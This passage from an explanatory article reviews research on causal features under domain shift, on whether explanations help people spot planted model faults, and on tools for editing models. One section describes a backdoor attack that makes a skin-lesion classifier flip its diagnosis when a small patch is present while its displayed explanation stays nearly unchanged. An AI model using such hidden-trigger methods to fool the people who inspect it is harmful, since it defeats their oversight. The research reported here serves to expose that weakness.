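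| Change the feature in the world, preferably at random | Whether it affects the outcome there | The change is feasible and ethical, and the effect carries over to other places |
| Consult experts and published research | Which way the influence probably runs | The research is right and applies to these records |

Swapping a feature, such as the background, works well for images because people can see that a duck pasted onto grass is still a duck. But in a table of patient records, changing one column can create a patient who could not exist, and nobody knows what the outcome would have been.

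*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes invariant causal prediction, a well-known method that automates the comparison between settings. The method tests every subset of the features, including the empty one, to see whether the outcome's distribution given that subset is the same in every setting. It then returns the features that all the passing subsets share.

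If two hospitals use the same blood test but exposure varies more among one hospital's patients, the spread of y differs between the hospitals, so the empty subset fails. The test alone also fails. Exposure passes both alone and together with the test. It is the only feature in both passing subsets, so the method correctly returns exposure. If the patients are alike and only the noise in the test differs, the spread of y is the same in both hospitals, so the empty subset passes and the method returns nothing.

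According to Kostin and colleagues, the method often returns nothing in practice, either because the settings are too similar or because an unmeasured factor influences both the features and the outcome. When Nastl and Hardt tried it on six real tasks, it returned a cause in only one. They also tried the PC algorithm, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence. It returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks, including the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though unemployment more plausibly affects the number of weeks worked.

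A relationship that is stable across the training settings may still fail in a new one. Exposure and the test together passed in the first pair of hospitals, but the link could still break in a third hospital with a different laboratory. Experimental findings may not carry over either. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. Expert knowledge also often suggests that causes run in both directions. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and insulin treatment can make people gain weight.

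### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the claim about causes on 16 tasks, using tables about health, employment, education, social benefits and voting. Each table contains several domains, such as regions or types of insurance, and they kept one kind of domain out of training. For example, they tested the income models on New England, the unemployment models on people without a high school diploma, and the hospital mortality models on patients insured by Medicare.

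The researchers sorted the features by hand, relying on published research and, for some of the hospital data, on a doctor's advice. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider set, which they called arguably causal, added features that may both influence the outcome and respond to it, and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain. For diabetes, the strict set held 4 of the 25 features: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise went into the wider set because people with diabetes have reason to change how they live. The researchers classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning that the outcome influences them.

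The researchers trained about 42,000 models on the three main feature sets. In all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, models with every available feature had the best accuracy in both the original and the new domains, and the wider causal set beat the strict one. Restricting the features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with the strict set. The strict set had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where its model predicted the most common outcome for every patient.

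Much of the strict set's poor performance comes from how few features it contained. In 7 of the 16 tasks, its models essentially predicted the most common answer. For income, it held only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education was left out because it was classed as only "arguably causal", since family money also pays for education. For hospital mortality, it held 5 of 7,491 features. Comparing such a model with one that uses every feature mostly measures how useful the missing information is. The wider set is a fairer test of the idea. Its accuracy drop was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining features brought no extra robustness.

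Five tasks had anti-causal features, like the blood test in the worked example. Models that used only these features did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy there in all five.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, to check whether the result depended on how they had sorted the features. A subset clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, a set of online exercises tested at new schools. All the winning subsets lacked the feature that names the skill an exercise tests, such as rounding. That skill is about as clear a cause of a right or wrong answer as any in the 16 tasks, so removing a cause helped in this case.

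On the eight tasks with enough training domains, none of the training methods designed to find stable relationships improved on standard models trained on the wider causal set. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had similarly found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best special methods on all seven of its image datasets.

### Stable by-products and missing causes

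*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. In the income data, place of birth and race were both on the strict list, yet their relationship with income changed a great deal between domains. The same was true of age and difficulty with vision in the data on public health insurance. For many of the non-causal features, the relationship with the outcome barely changed, so the full models had stable predictors that the causal models lacked.

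The researchers conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or faced unmeasured factors that affect both the features and the outcome, so the conditions for the guarantee did not hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, since they say their results don't contradict the theory but question how often its assumptions are met. They disagree about how to use the word "causal". If a feature may count as causal only after someone has checked that its link with the outcome is stable, the claim that causal features are stable can never be false. Place of birth could well affect income, and affect it differently in New England, much as class size seems to have a different effect in California.

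Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome is the sum of one "causal" feature, several "non-causal" ones and noise. The model using all the features did better when nothing changed between training and testing, but the model using only the causal feature did better when the non-causal part changed sign. But the simulation computes the outcome from both kinds of feature, so the "non-causal" features are causes too. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that a model does better without a feature whose link with the outcome reverses after training.

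Unmeasured causes may also explain why extra features help. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates an outcome y that rises with x inside every setting. A hidden cause affects both x and y, and its average differs between settings, so a line through the pooled data slopes downwards. Ordinary regression and three methods designed for new settings all learn the wrong sign. Predictions in new settings improved when the researchers added another feature. This feature has no effect on y, but the hidden cause influences it, so it served as a stand-in for that cause.

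The group then compared feature sets on eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Its slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, *When Shifts Happen*, give these average accuracies in the new domains:

| Training method | Strict causal set | Arguably causal set | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
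| IRM, which seeks one rule that is best in every setting | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx, which evens out the error between settings | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strict set is worst in every row, but the arguably causal set does slightly better than the full set in three of the five. These numbers are averages over random, untuned settings of each method, which may be why they differ from Nastl and Hardt's results. The choice between the two larger sets seems to matter less than the choice of training method.

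To explain the pattern, Reddy and colleagues introduced a sign consistency metric. For each of five quantities, they take the cases where a larger feature set improves accuracy and calculate the fraction in which the quantity also moved in the helpful direction. Two of the quantities bear most directly on hidden causes. The first is how much information the features give about the outcome within a setting, which should be high. The second is how much information the setting adds about the outcome once the features are known, which should be low. The fraction for the first quantity ranged from 0.64 for VREx to 0.89 for XGBoost, and the fraction for the second was between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five methods. The other three quantities tracked accuracy less closely, with fractions between 0.17 and 0.67.

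The high fractions for the first two quantities fit the idea that extra features stand in for hidden causes, but they show only that these quantities move together with accuracy. The measurements are also doubtful. Reddy and colleagues put the second quantity at about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, but nothing can reveal more than 1 bit about a yes-or-no outcome. Their examples of hidden causes in the real data, such as state economic policies that affect both income and food stamps, came from asking the language model GPT-4o. The simulation shows that hidden causes can produce the pattern, but the evidence that they did so in the real datasets is weaker.

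### Do the tests contain shifts that break spurious links?

Another objection is that the datasets may not test whether spurious features do harm. On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a spurious feature did serious harm, models that relied on it more would be more accurate on the original data and less accurate on the new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern appears because these benchmarks contain no shift that makes the spurious correlations harmful. Ordinary training then performs best because using every correlation does not lower accuracy on the new data.

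Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung from x-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing it at a hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube would not reveal this problem.

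*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test can expose reliance on a non-causal feature only if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new data or become noisy enough. In the worked example, raising the variance of u from 0.25 to 1 makes the blood test four times as noisy, but the full model still predicts better, so a benchmark with that shift would favor models that rely on the by-product. The variance would have to exceed 1.5 for the benchmark to penalize that reliance. When Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, most still had accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original data also tended to have higher accuracy on the new data. Waterbirds avoids the problem because its test images are designed to break the link between bird and background.

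Averages can also hide such failures. Models that are more accurate on the original data are usually more accurate on new data too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples where this pattern fails. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the new data, in which the models with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy on the new data. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but the paper reports that the examples in each group are related in meaning, and chance would rarely produce coherent groups that large.

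Selecting benchmarks in which spurious correlations break is the right way to test whether a method still works when they do, but it cannot show how often they break in practice because it excludes datasets in which they hold. Nastl and Hardt's tasks come closer to answering that question for ordinary tabular data about people. In those tasks, the useful correlations mostly held when the region, school or insurer changed. Their critics have shown that this result is little guide to settings where the correlations reverse, but neither side has measured how common such settings are.

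But some breaks are predictable, and Nastl and Hardt name two cases where causal methods may help. One is the pneumonia data, where acting on the asthma pattern would end it. The other is a hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. Models trained on the hospital's raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change. Accuracy held up well when researchers first grouped the measurements into expert-defined clinical concepts, so that several records of the same bodily quantity counted as one. The grouping may have worked because the concepts are causes, or because they kept their meaning when the software changed.

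### Choosing with a few examples from the new setting

An engineer who has some labelled cases from the new setting can test whether relying on a feature helps there without settling the general argument. If the engineer sees that a model gives the blood test a weight of 0.8, they can train a second model without the test and compare the two on those cases.

Kostin and colleagues worked out how many cases this takes for linear regression. They give the example of a skin cancer model applied to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different there, and a second may or may not. Causal knowledge rules out any model that uses the first symptom, which leaves one model that includes the second symptom and one that uses only the causes. No amount of the original data can show which one to use, because the data contain no information about whether the second symptom changes.

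The number of new cases needed to choose among M candidates is roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best candidate's error and the next best's. In the worked example, the gap between the two models is 0.32 if the variance of u rises to 1 and 0.064 if it rises to 1.4, so the second comparison needs about five times as many cases. With a large gap and plenty of original data, choosing among candidates can take far fewer new cases than training from scratch. If the gap is too small to detect with the cases available, no procedure can reliably find the better candidate, but picking the wrong one then adds little error.

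## Do people find more errors with a transparent model?

Someone has to notice that a model relies on a feature before anyone can test whether that feature is a cause. In the pneumonia, intensive care and earthquake cases, the people who read the curves were researchers who knew the method well and had plenty of time. Their success is weak evidence of how well an ordinary engineer or user would do.

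Developers and users also look for different kinds of error. A developer looks for systematic faults before release, such as a model that overestimates the risk for every manhole with a solid cover. A user has to notice that a single output is wrong, perhaps because the case is unlike anything in the training data. The developer can study the model itself, but the user mainly has to examine the case, and reading the model leaves less time for that.

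### Heat maps and planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested post-hoc explanations, the usual alternative to a transparent model, as debugging tools. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network sorted empty scenes of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers applied 15 attribution methods, which score each pixel by its contribution to the answer and display the scores as a heat map.

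They scored the heat maps on their similarity to two reference maps, where 1 means identical. The stricter reference put all the weight on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and two scored below 0.08. Against the looser reference, all 15 scored at least 0.78. Most of the maps therefore highlighted the planted background.

In the same study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they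 expected, yet some still recommended the faulty model. They were more firmly against a model trained on mislabelled images, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they judged it mainly by its predictions, which do not reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature as long as the answers are right.

A sky behind every bird is also easy to spot. In a second study, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted less obvious signals in the training images of one class: a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then tested what happens when the tester doesn't know what to look for. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand x-rays, grading knee x-rays and recognising dog breeds.

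To confirm that a network relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the planted class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then compared heat maps of tagged images with a map that marks only the tag. The table gives the range of similarity across four attribution methods.

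| Task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee x-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the ranges for these two cases were nearly the same, so an engineer could not tell a fault from a false alarm. On images without the tag, most methods gave noticeably different maps for faulty and sound networks. This difference is little help in practice, because an engineer rarely has a sound network to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

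The researchers also tried TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied those as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they supplied that. It raised no false alarms about sound networks. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and sound networks looked alike. A third kind of method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It brought up marked training images for all three signals, but only if the tester started from an image that had the mark.

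The study ended with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5, and some of them received a hint that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound, no hint | Faulty, no hint | Sound, hint | Faulty, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
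| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three explanations made people less willing to recommend the faulty model, but without a hint, median ratings stayed at 3 or higher. Showing people the influential training images lowered their ratings of the fault-free model just as much. Only people given both the hint and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model.

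A transparent image model might not make the blur easier to find. A concept bottleneck shows the concepts its designers chose, and they are unlikely to have included "blurred background".

### Data scientists and planted data faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, compared a transparent model with a post-hoc method. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a set of census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an explainable boosting machine and its curves, and the other five had SHAP plots of an opaque model with almost the same accuracy. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise.

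| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours cut into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| Records from 1994 used to predict present-day incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

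The first four problems were in the features themselves. Participants found them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though each question directed them to the relevant feature and any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The replaced ages are the same kind of fault as the filled-in oxygen values in the intensive care data, and they produced a spike in the curve at 38. One participant with the transparent model noticed the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person could see exactly what the model computed but took the spike as a fact about income. Kaur and colleagues pool the errors found with the two tools, and groups of six and five would have been too small to compare anyway.

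Their follow-up survey divided 197 respondents with machine learning experience between the same two tools, which was enough for a comparison. About half saw the real plots, while the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People with the transparent model read the plots more accurately and found the work less demanding than people with SHAP. When the names were rearranged, they also had less confidence in the underlying model than the SHAP users did.

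That doubt rarely affected their decisions. Few people in any group voiced a suspicion, and neither the tool nor the rearranged names significantly changed how ready they thought the model was for use. Only 18% rated its readiness low. This may be partly because they didn't understand the plots, since fewer than 2% could accurately explain the score on the axis of a feature's curve.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, used bicycle rentals, a subject that everyone understands. They deliberately trained an explainable boosting machine on too little rental data, which gave it implausible curves, such as one showing more rentals in high winds. The 42 participants worked in business roles and knew the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, with the curves in view and feedback after each answer.

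Participants were then asked to pick, from six options, the range of each feature where the model was most wrong. They were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. If people either recognised the faulty range or guessed at random, they recognised about a fifth of the faulty ranges. Their own rental predictions were off by 99 on average, compared with 121 for the model's. The curves may not explain these results, because participants also had the feedback and their common sense about cycling in the wind, and nobody did the task without the curves. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group with an opaque model. Participants did no better with a chatbot that answered questions about the curves than with a page of written answers.

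### Noticing a single wrong prediction

The largest experiments concern users and individual outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model was a weighted sum of either all eight facts or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the model's prediction.

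In the first experiment, 495 people saw the model's weights, 503 had an opaque model and 252 had no model. They practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for this apartment was much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw either model's weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people with an opaque model did. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. So people who can predict a model, as workers could with Wong and colleagues' sparse layer, evidently don't always catch its mistakes. For a less odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms,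 people with transparent and opaque models stayed about equally close to the model's prediction.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the earlier disadvantage. The weights may have overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd layout. Alternatively, the guesses people made in the first two experiments may have influenced their estimates. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who saw the weights guessed a high figure, which stayed on the screen and may have pulled their own estimate up.

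The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. About half of its 800 participants saw a red message warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again made smaller corrections, so the guessing step cannot fully explain this effect. With the message, people corrected the price more, and their corrections no longer differed significantly between the transparent and opaque versions.

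This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, because a message pointing out the oddity would help anyone who had missed it, whatever the reason. The experiments are also limited because the participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and the model was a simple sum for one kind of decision.

The researchers designed the odd apartments after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The visible weight therefore helped them look for a systematic fault, even though it seems to have hindered people who were checking one price.

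People may also find a transparent model's exact explanation too hard to apply. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct explanations, only some did much better than chance. Examples may be easier to use than scores. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) found that the method for choosing similar examples affected how well non-experts could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

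### Image models that show the wrong parts

People who read a part-prototype network face a further problem, because the network compares lists of numbers rather than the pictures it displays. Each picture is a patch whose numbers match a stored prototype. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) exploited this in ProtoViT, a recent part-prototype network. They trained it to recognise bird species, ran photographs of cars through it, and replaced each prototype's numbers with those of the car patch whose numbers were closest. They then retrained the last layer.

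| Version of ProtoViT | Original bird prototypes | Car prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

Two of the three versions lost at most 2.5 points of accuracy with car prototypes. One of the altered networks recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by its eye's similarity to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

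An engineer would probably notice whole cars among the prototypes, although small patches are harder to identify. The prototypes in the last column are more worrying because they come from species outside the dataset, so they would look plausible to someone who isn't an ornithologist. An engineer who sees a wing paired with a similar wing could naturally assume that the network matched them for the reasons a person would. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. They tested networks, not people, but they cite a 2022 user study by Kim and others that compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heat map, and documented the bias.

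In their second attack, they retrained PIP-Net, another prototype network, to change its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small patch appeared in a corner of the image. They also trained it to keep its internal numbers close to those for the unmarked image, so that the displayed explanation would barely change. The patch changed between 82% and 91% of diagnoses, depending on the version, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.1 to 4.8 points. The attack requires control over training, and an accidental fault would have no training objective to hide it.

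Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks are harder to manipulate in these ways. A bottleneck learns its concepts from labels, so nobody can simply swap them for car parts, and a person can check a named concept against the image. They don't test this claim, however, and their argument doesn't rule out concept leakage.

### Which tasks and people benefit

Experience seems to make people more critical. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, respondents with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave the model lower readiness ratings. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a dataset with SHAP. The experts began with hypotheses and consulted the plots selectively, while the novices followed the plots, which risked over-reliance but also made them thorough. The novices answered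 81% of the questions about the data and model correctly, against 74% for the experts, a small difference for groups of this size.

A transparent model is therefore most likely to help developers who know the subject, can read the plots and are looking for systematic faults. Someone checking individual outputs may gain more from a warning about unusual inputs, or from making their own estimate before they see the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both, and also suggest hiding the model's weights until the user asks for them.

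Explanations in general seem to add little to people's performance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of many experiments and found that people did better with AI and explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with AI alone. Gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and there was no significant difference between types of explanation.

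Few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. Even a human study may only record opinions, such as willingness to recommend a model, which Adebayo and colleagues measured in both of their studies. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured corrections to individual prices. Kaur and colleagues and Kruschel and colleagues counted the faults that people found in a model, but with only 11 and 42 participants. None of these researchers gave two groups of developers the same faulty model and let only one group see inside it.

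## Once a fault is found, can it be removed?

A developer can repair a fault in an additive model by hand, because the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and redrawing one curve leaves the other features' contributions unchanged. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit these curves with a mouse instead of code. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, replaces it with a straight line, forces it to keep rising or falling, or removes that part's effect.

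Forcing a curve to rise makes the smallest change that removes every dip, giving more weight to steps with more patients. Suppose three neighbouring steps have heights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 and contain 100, 100 and 300 patients. The tool keeps the first step at 0.4 and sets the other two to their weighted average, 0.525.

### What an edited curve changes

A doctor on the team used the tool on a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at one hospital. The model's risk curve for body temperature peaked at about 96°F, although a child at 95°F should be in at least as much danger. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The doctor drew a line across the peak and flattened the dip. For breathing rate, the doctor forced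 the curve to rise instead of drawing a straight line, which preserved a plateau at moderately fast rates. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who mostly don't need treatment for sepsis.

Some of the edits were value judgements. The model predicted a lower risk at very low blood pressures, and the doctor raised it. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had readings in the lowest range, and most of those readings were probably errors. The doctor still wanted the model to treat such readings as high risk, because a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

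The overall accuracy score is almost useless for judging edits like these. In the pneumonia model, the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to the level of people 30 years younger. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool's comparison of the affected patients with everyone else showed that a disproportionate number were women.

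The team also set the asthma term to zero, so that the model treats patients with asthma as average. Refitting the model later without the asthma feature can undo that edit, because correlated features can reproduce its effect. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the records also list inhalers, which are used by 90% of patients with asthma and 5% of other patients. Two-thirds of inhaler users then have asthma, compared with about 1% of non-users. The refitted inhaler curve would lower the predicted risk by about two-thirds as much as the asthma term did, even if inhalers themselves make no difference. Wang and colleagues edited trained models without refitting them, so their cases don't show how often this happens. But most of the seven data scientists who tried the tool said they normally fix odd curves by changing the features, for example by removing one, and retraining.

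The edit also can't supply missing information. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care, but the records show how they fared with it. Zero is a guess that Wang and colleagues call conservative, since the true risk may well be above average, and they say further experiments are needed. Only data on similar patients who received ordinary care could show which value is right.

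Experts may also disagree about whether a curve is faulty. The seven data scientists worked on a model that predicted loan repayment, and it gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised these applicants' scores anyway. One didn't want to punish people for having no debt. The other wanted the relationship to run in a single direction, but worried that with such a tool, people could "just add whatever relationship they want".

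### Correcting a concept for one case

A concept bottleneck model allows a narrower repair. A person can overwrite a wrong concept value, and the second half of the model then recomputes the answer.

Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the values recorded in the dataset. On the knee x-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

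Independent training gave the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected, but did slightly worse than the other two schemes when none were. It had trained the second half of the model on true concept values, which are what corrections supply, while the other schemes had used predicted values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* repeated the independent training and reports that the error fell from 0.44 with predicted concepts to 0.16 when the same second half received all ten true values.

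Corrections can also do harm. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with very little weight on the concepts, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the model's second half was a simple weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, even though the two versions were about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers could not explain this.

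On the bird photographs, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the possible wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. They corrected the groups in random order and needed several to produce a large gain. Independently trained models again benefited most. In the other two schemes, the second half of the model takes raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, so they had to replace each score with one typical of a confident "yes" or "no". A joint model that used probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but before any were made it got the species wrong 22.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary joint model.

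All these corrections came from the dataset, so they show what someone who always agreed with its labels could achieve. A real person would have trouble matching that on the birds, because the models already got about 97% of the attributes right. Someone who overwrote every attribute and got 5% wrong would make the concepts less accurate. Overwriting only the clearly wrong values would be better, but the person would have to notice them, and the apartment-price experiments suggest that people often don't. The knee labels are more realistic because most came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist and a model together could beat either alone, but say that careful studies with people are needed to show it.

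### Concept leakage

Correcting a value fixes only one case. If the model detects webbed feet partly from the water around them, it will make the same mistake on the next photograph. A lasting repair has to stop the model from using the water. Deleting a concept called "water" may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information.

The single-concept test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* shows how much extra information a concept's value can carry. On the knee x-rays, a predictor given one concept's true value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. With their own value for one concept, the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. For one concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model's value, so nearly all the useful information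 in the model's value was unrelated to the named concept.

This is possible because the bottleneck holds a decimal number, while the concept has only a few levels. A joint model can output 1.1 for one knee and 1.4 for another. Both round to grade 1 for bone spurs, so the concept looks correct, but the second half can use the difference to predict more severe arthritis. Sequential training does not train the first half to do this, and its errors were much closer to those obtained with the true concepts. Its errors were still slightly lower than those for nine of the ten concepts, possibly because a decimal guess shows how borderline the x-ray is.

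The researchers also used heat maps to check which parts of a bird photograph each concept depended on. With all three heat-map methods, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so information about the answer leaking through the concepts isn't the only cause. The labels may contribute, because all birds of a species have the same recorded leg colour in this dataset, and a network can get the colour right by recognising the species from its plumage. The researchers suspect that heat maps may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and the experiments with planted hospital tags give another reason to be cautious about the maps.

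### Teaching a model to avoid a concept

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, tried to make such deletions last. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works on networks that compare parts of an image with stored prototypes:

1. For each prototype, the user looks at the training images that match it most strongly and marks any match that seems irrelevant, such as a blue square that appears in every photograph of one species.
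2. The software cuts out the matching patch and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The user can also mark good matches, which go on a second list.
3. Training resumes with two extra terms in the error. One penalises prototypes for resembling the forbidden patches, and the other rewards them for resembling the good ones.
4. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until nothing looks wrong.

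Earlier methods required people to outline the irrelevant pixels in many separate images. In ProtoPDebug, one mark applies to every image, because a blue square is irrelevant wherever it appears. The penalty also discourages the network from relearning the square.

However, ProtoPDebug doesn't change the training images. If most waterbirds still appear on water, the network can lower its error by learning some other sign of water that isn't on the list. CBDebug, the method in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), therefore changes the data as well. First, a person marks the concepts that the model should not use. CBDebug sets the weights of those concepts to zero and then works in four steps.

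The model's first half scores every training image on the deleted concepts, such as how much "beach" or "forest" it contains. A few marks from the user therefore produce approximate labels for thousands of images.

To reweight the data, the software pairs each image's scores with its class, then makes a copy with the classes shuffled, which breaks any link between bird and background. A small classifier learns to estimate the probability η that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, and each image gets the weight η/(1 − η). Combinations that are rarer in the real data than in the shuffled copy get large weights.

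The Waterbirds dataset has 56 images of waterbirds on land. Shuffling would produce about 825, so perfect labels would give each of the 56 a weight of 825/56, or about 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights, calculated from the group counts, with the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one user's feedback.

| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
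|---|---|---|---|
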